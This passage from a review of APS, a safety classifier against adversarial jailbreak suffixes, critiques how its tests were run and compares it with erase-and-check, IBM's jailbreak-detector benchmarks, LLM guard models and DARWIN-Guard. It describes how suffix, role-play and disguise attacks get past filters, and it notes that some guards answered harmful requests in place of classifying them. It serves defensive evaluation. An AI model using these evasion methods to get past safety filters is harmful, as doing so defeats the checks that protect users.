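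The experiment lacks a control that would show how much the suffixes matter. APS Random, APS Pseudo and GCG CLS all had AdvBench requests in their training data, and none of the other classifiers in the attack test did. A fourth classifier, trained on the plain AdvBench requests with no noise in any of its data, would separate the effect of seeing those requests from the effect of the noise. It might have failed badly, as APS without BAND did on noisy AdvBench text, or it might have stopped most of the attacks. The preprint's comparison of APS WP_20 with APS without BAND is fairer on this point, because the noisy data were the only difference between them.

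### Were the test requests new?

The 2024 paper doesn't say how Kim and colleagues divided AdvBench's 520 requests between training and testing. If they tested the classifier on requests it was trained on, a perfect score would be almost worthless. The reported percentages strongly suggest that the attack test used 312 requests, or 60% of the total. Falcon's 44.9% can't be a share of all 520, since 233 successes would give 44.8% and 234 would give 45.0%, but it matches 140 out of 312. One of APS Random's rates, 1.28%, matches 4 out of 312, and nearly all the other rates in the attack test fit 312 as well.

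The most likely explanation is that the authors kept 60% of AdvBench for the attack test and used the rest for training and validation. They don't state this, and it is an inference from rounded numbers. If it's right, the requests in the attack test were new to the classifier, though they came from the same source as the training requests.

The classification test, by contrast, seems to have used all 520 AdvBench requests, at least for the Moderation API. Its F1 score of 19.4 on the plain requests corresponds to catching 56 out of 520, and no whole number out of 312 gives that score. If Kim and colleagues tested APS on the same full set, the 100.0 that both noise-trained versions scored on AdvBench partly reflects requests they were trained on.

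The test would be fairly easy even with a clean split between training and test data, because AdvBench requests resemble each other in form as well as in subject. The printed examples begin with phrases such as "Teach people how to", "Instruct people on how to" and "Create a program that can". A classifier trained on about 200 of these requests, each with seven suffixes, can learn the style of the collection.

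Kim and colleagues also trained each version of APS only once. Two copies of the same classifier can differ because training starts from random values in the new layers and takes the examples in random order. Without repeated runs, the size of those differences is unknown. The gap between 52.6 and 74.2 on noisy text in 2023 is too wide, and too consistent across the noisy versions, for them to matter much. They could matter for the gap between APS Random and APS Pseudo under GCG attack, which is at most six prompts per language model. After zero successes in 312 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1% for attacks of the same kind, by the usual rule of thumb that puts the 95% upper limit at 3 divided by the number of attempts.

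## How it compares with other safeguards, and what its tests leave out

Nobody outside the Irvine group appears to have published a replication of APS, so the evidence here comes from similar systems. Kim and colleagues did not attack the classifier directly, try the popular role-play jailbreaks, or measure how often it blocks ordinary requests to an assistant. They compared it with only two older classifiers.

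### Attacks aimed at the classifier

The GCG suffixes in *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* targeted only the language models. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could also search for text that it marks as safe. When Kumar and colleagues attacked their own DistilBERT filter directly, its detection rate fell to zero.

Their filter used the same encoder as APS but had no BAND-style training, and nobody knows whether BAND would have helped. It might not have, because BAND mostly uses random noise, which trains a classifier to handle typical nonsense, while someone attacking the classifier directly searches for an unusual string that it handles badly. But someone attacking a whole system needs a suffix that fools both the classifier and the language model, which is harder than fooling either alone.

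The defence that Kumar and colleagues built around this filter, erase-and-check, doesn't require it to ignore noise at all. For a suffix attack it works like this:

1. The filter checks the whole prompt.
2. The program deletes the last token, and the filter checks what is left. This repeats until the program has deleted d tokens, a limit that the developer chooses.
3. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system blocks the prompt.

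Suppose an attacker adds a suffix α to a harmful request P, and α is no longer than d tokens. At some point the program will have deleted exactly the suffix, and the filter will be checking P by itself. If the filter recognises P as harmful, the system must block P + α, whatever α contains. Across a set of harmful requests, this gives:

detection rate on attacked requests ≥ the filter's detection rate on plain requests

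A developer can therefore calculate the guaranteed detection rate from plain harmful requests, without generating any attacks. The DistilBERT filter flagged all 120 of its harmful test requests, so its guaranteed rate on them is 100%. With Llama 2, a general language model, as the filter, the rate was 92% on all 520 AdvBench requests. The DistilBERT version let through about 98% of 120 harmless test prompts.

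These tests were fairly easy. The filter had been trained on the other 400 AdvBench requests, and ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, which include requests to describe the life of Marie Curie and the traditions of Halloween. The guarantee doesn't cover requests that the filter misses even without a suffix, or suffixes longer than d.

Erase-and-check would work with APS too. The 2023 version without noisy training data caught 86% of plain AdvBench requests, so the procedure would guarantee catching at least 86% of them with any added suffix within the length limit. It would also produce more false positives, because a harmless prompt has to pass every check. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure would be lower, since the shortened versions are nearly identical. However, APS has never trained on prompts that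 stop mid-sentence, so it might flag more of them. Kumar and colleagues added shortened harmless prompts to their training data for this reason.

The running time depends on where the attacker can put the extra text. For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the filter runs at most 21 times. If the text can be anywhere in the prompt, the program has to try deleting every stretch. With d set to 30, this raised the average time per harmless prompt from 0.02 to 0.30 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. If the attacker can scatter single tokens through the prompt, the program has to try deleting every combination of tokens. Allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

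Faster variants lack the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. Another variant repeatedly deletes the token whose removal makes the rest look most harmful. After nine rounds, it caught over 94% of attacked prompts and blocked fewer than 4% of harmless ones. But the attack in these tests targeted the plain filter, so an attack designed against the variants might do better.

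### Jailbreaks without a suffix

Training on BAND's suffixes doesn't expose the classifier to requests hidden in stories or role-play instructions. Some of the underlying corpora contain human-written manipulative messages, but the attack tests include none.

The broadest evidence on how small encoders handle other jailbreaks comes from *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, in which Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM (2025) compared 15 defences. They trained several simple classifiers, including BERT and DeBERTa, a later encoder of similar design. The training data mixed harmless prompts with many kinds of attack, including GCG. They then tested all the defences on unused prompts from the same sources and on prompts from sources absent from the training data, including "Do Anything Now" prompts and jailbreaks from a public collection.

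| Defence | Seconds per prompt | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources | Recall, familiar sources | Recall, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.01 | 94.3 | 57.8 | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| DeBERTa | 0.02 | 97.0 | 67.2 | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.14 | 82.6 | 47.4 | 73.3% | 49.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 0.95 | 91.1 | 56.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 18 | 59.1 | 16.3 | 74.5% | 55.9% |
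| Perplexity filter | 0.08 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.3% |

Meta's Llama Guard 2 and IBM's Granite Guardian are language models with about 8 billion parameters each. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt to try to disrupt any adversarial suffix, and relies on the language model to refuse.

The encoders did worse on new sources, but by less than their F1 scores suggest. Attacks made up 16% of the prompts from familiar sources but only 3.5% of those from new ones, which lowers precision even if a classifier flags the same share of attacks and the same share of other prompts. Recall doesn't depend on how common attacks are, and it fell by 17 percentage points for BERT and only 5 for DeBERTa. The new prompts also seem to have been harder in general, since Llama Guard 2's recall fell by 24 points even though IBM hadn't trained it on either group of sources.

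A small encoder can compete with a guard many times its size. BERT needed less than 3% as much memory as Llama Guard 2 and had higher F1 and recall on both sets. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that either the public datasets cover jailbreaks well enough for simple classifiers to learn them, or the large guards do generalise better but the available data are too narrow to show it.

The training data may matter more than the design of the encoder. ProtectAI's ready-made guard uses the same DeBERTa model that IBM started from, but its recall on the new sources was 55.1%, compared with 91.0% for IBM's version. Part of the difference is that ProtectAI trained its guard to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions, while more than a quarter of the attacks in that test came from a collection of plain harmful requests. Still, the result fits Kim and colleagues' view that safety classifiers miss what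 their training data don't cover. It also suggests that APS would need many more kinds of attack in its training data before it could serve as a general filter.

The perplexity filter did worst of all. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Gibberish scores much higher, so a filter can block any prompt above some threshold. Zizzo and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. Jain and colleagues had found that such filters catch ordinary GCG suffixes, but most of the attacks in the IBM tests are readable prose. The published accuracy and recall imply that the filter blocked about 10% of harmless prompts from familiar sources and 15% from new ones. In both cases, it blocked a smaller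 share of the attacks.

Kim and colleagues had expected the filter to have trouble with numbers and code, which are improbable as prose, and doubted that one threshold could suit every kind of input. They also rejected paraphrasing, in which a language model rewrites the prompt to try to remove the suffix. Paraphrasing stops the attacks well, but *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* cites experiments by Jain's group in which it made the final answers substantially worse. Running a language model twice can also double the cost, and the user has to wait for the rewrite before the answer starts.

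### Harmless prompts that a filter blocks

The IBM tests also help estimate false positives, because their new sources include 10,327 harmless prompts, such as everyday questions about physical objects and messages that people had sent to chatbots. BERT's precision fell from 97.0% on familiar sources to 47.1% on new ones, so more than half of the prompts it blocked from the new sources were harmless.

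The lower share of attacks explains part of this fall in precision. Judging by its precision and recall, BERT blocked about 0.5% of harmless prompts from familiar sources and 3.1% from new ones. If the rate had stayed at 0.5%, precision on the new sources would have been about 83%. The rest of the drop, from 83% to 47%, happened because BERT wrongly blocked a larger share of the harmless prompts from new sources.

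A false positive rate of 3.1% could be too high for real traffic, which probably contains an even smaller share of attacks. If 100 out of 100,000 prompts were harmful, a classifier with BERT's rates on new sources would catch 75 of them and block about 3,100 harmless prompts, or roughly 41 for every harmful one it caught.

APS could well do worse than IBM's safeguard on ordinary requests. IBM's training sources included more than 300,000 harmless instructions and chat messages, while most of the safe examples for APS were Wikipedia discussions and small talk.

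APS Random might handle harmless text with odd strings in it, such as a question followed by a serial number or some stray characters, better than BERT would, because it trained on many such examples. This is less certain for APS Pseudo because of the possible shortcut in its training data. Neither version has been tested on source code or error logs.

In another IBM test, Zizzo and colleagues gave a language model a list of rules modelled on NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, and asked it whether each prompt complied. The rules banned code, garbled language and a dozen other things. This filter blocked about 36% of harmless prompts from familiar sources and more than 60% from new ones. The results don't separate the effects of the individual rules, but developers should be wary of banning all garbled language to stop gibberish suffixes.

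### Current guard models

Neither APS paper tests a guard built on a large language model. These guards have much more general knowledge than DistilBERT but can still be unreliable on new attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on about 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

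Some of the gaps in accuracy are misleading because accuracy counts harmless prompts that a guard passes as well as harmful ones that it blocks. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless, while the public collections contained hundreds of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy dropped from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones, but it blocked only 21.8% of harmful prompts across the whole study. It did badly on both new and public harmful prompts, and the harmless public prompts raised its public score. Qwen3Guard's drop is more serious because it blocked 82.0% of harmful prompts overall.

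Most of the new prompts put a request in a professional setting, such as research or corporate security. In one, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the company's vendor database. In another, the user asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a guard could reasonably allow. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but some of the apparent failures may be disagreements over what deserves blocking. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. These limitations can't easily explain a fall of 57 points. Young suspects that some guards had trained on the public test prompts or on very similar ones, though the study can't prove it.

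APS would probably struggle with these prompts too, because they contain no gibberish for BAND to help with and many have no openly harmful wording. But APS is an encoder whose only output is a probability, so it can't answer a harmful request instead of classifying it, as two of the guards that write their verdicts as text sometimes did. Nvidia's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses, and one of IBM's guards did it in 11.1%.

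Larger versions of the same model didn't always score higher. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma outscored the 9-billion one, and Llama Guard 3 1B outscored the 8B version. But the smaller Llama Guard scored higher partly because it blocked far more prompts of all kinds, including 36% of harmless ones, compared with 3% for the larger version.

DARWIN-Guard uses a more advanced version of the idea behind BAND, which is to change how a prompt looks while keeping its label. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3Guard against a program that disguises prompts. The program searches for a disguise that makes the current guard give the wrong label, and the guard then trains on both the disguised prompt and the original. As the guard improves, the program develops new disguises. BAND's random noise does not change as its classifier improves.

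DARWIN-Guard caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average across nine test collections. The best of the other guards, YuFeng-XGuard, caught 89.0%, and Qwen3Guard caught 84.7%. A version of DARWIN-Guard trained on a fixed set of disguised prompts reached 89.6%, so generating new examples against the current guard added more than five points. This suggests that APS might also gain from noise that changes in response to its mistakes, although DARWIN-Guard's disguises are far more varied than suffixes.

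The program disguises both harmless and harmful prompts so that a strange format doesn't by itself indicate danger. Qi and colleagues tested what happens without this step. Their results are directly relevant to the Pseudo Attack data, where only harmful requests have optimised suffixes.

| Training data | Everyday questions passed | Harmless requests on sensitive topics passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts, both disguised | 98.8% | 80.0% |
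| Only the harmful prompts disguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

When only the harmful training prompts were disguised, the guard blocked almost a fifth of undisguised everyday questions. It also caught more harmful prompts, so a test made up entirely of attacks would have made the worse training method look better. AdvBench contains only attacks, so its results would not show whether APS Pseudo has a similar problem with everyday questions.

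Further training also helped DARWIN-Guard against types of attack that Qi and colleagues kept out of its training data. The share of these attacks that got past it fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the end.
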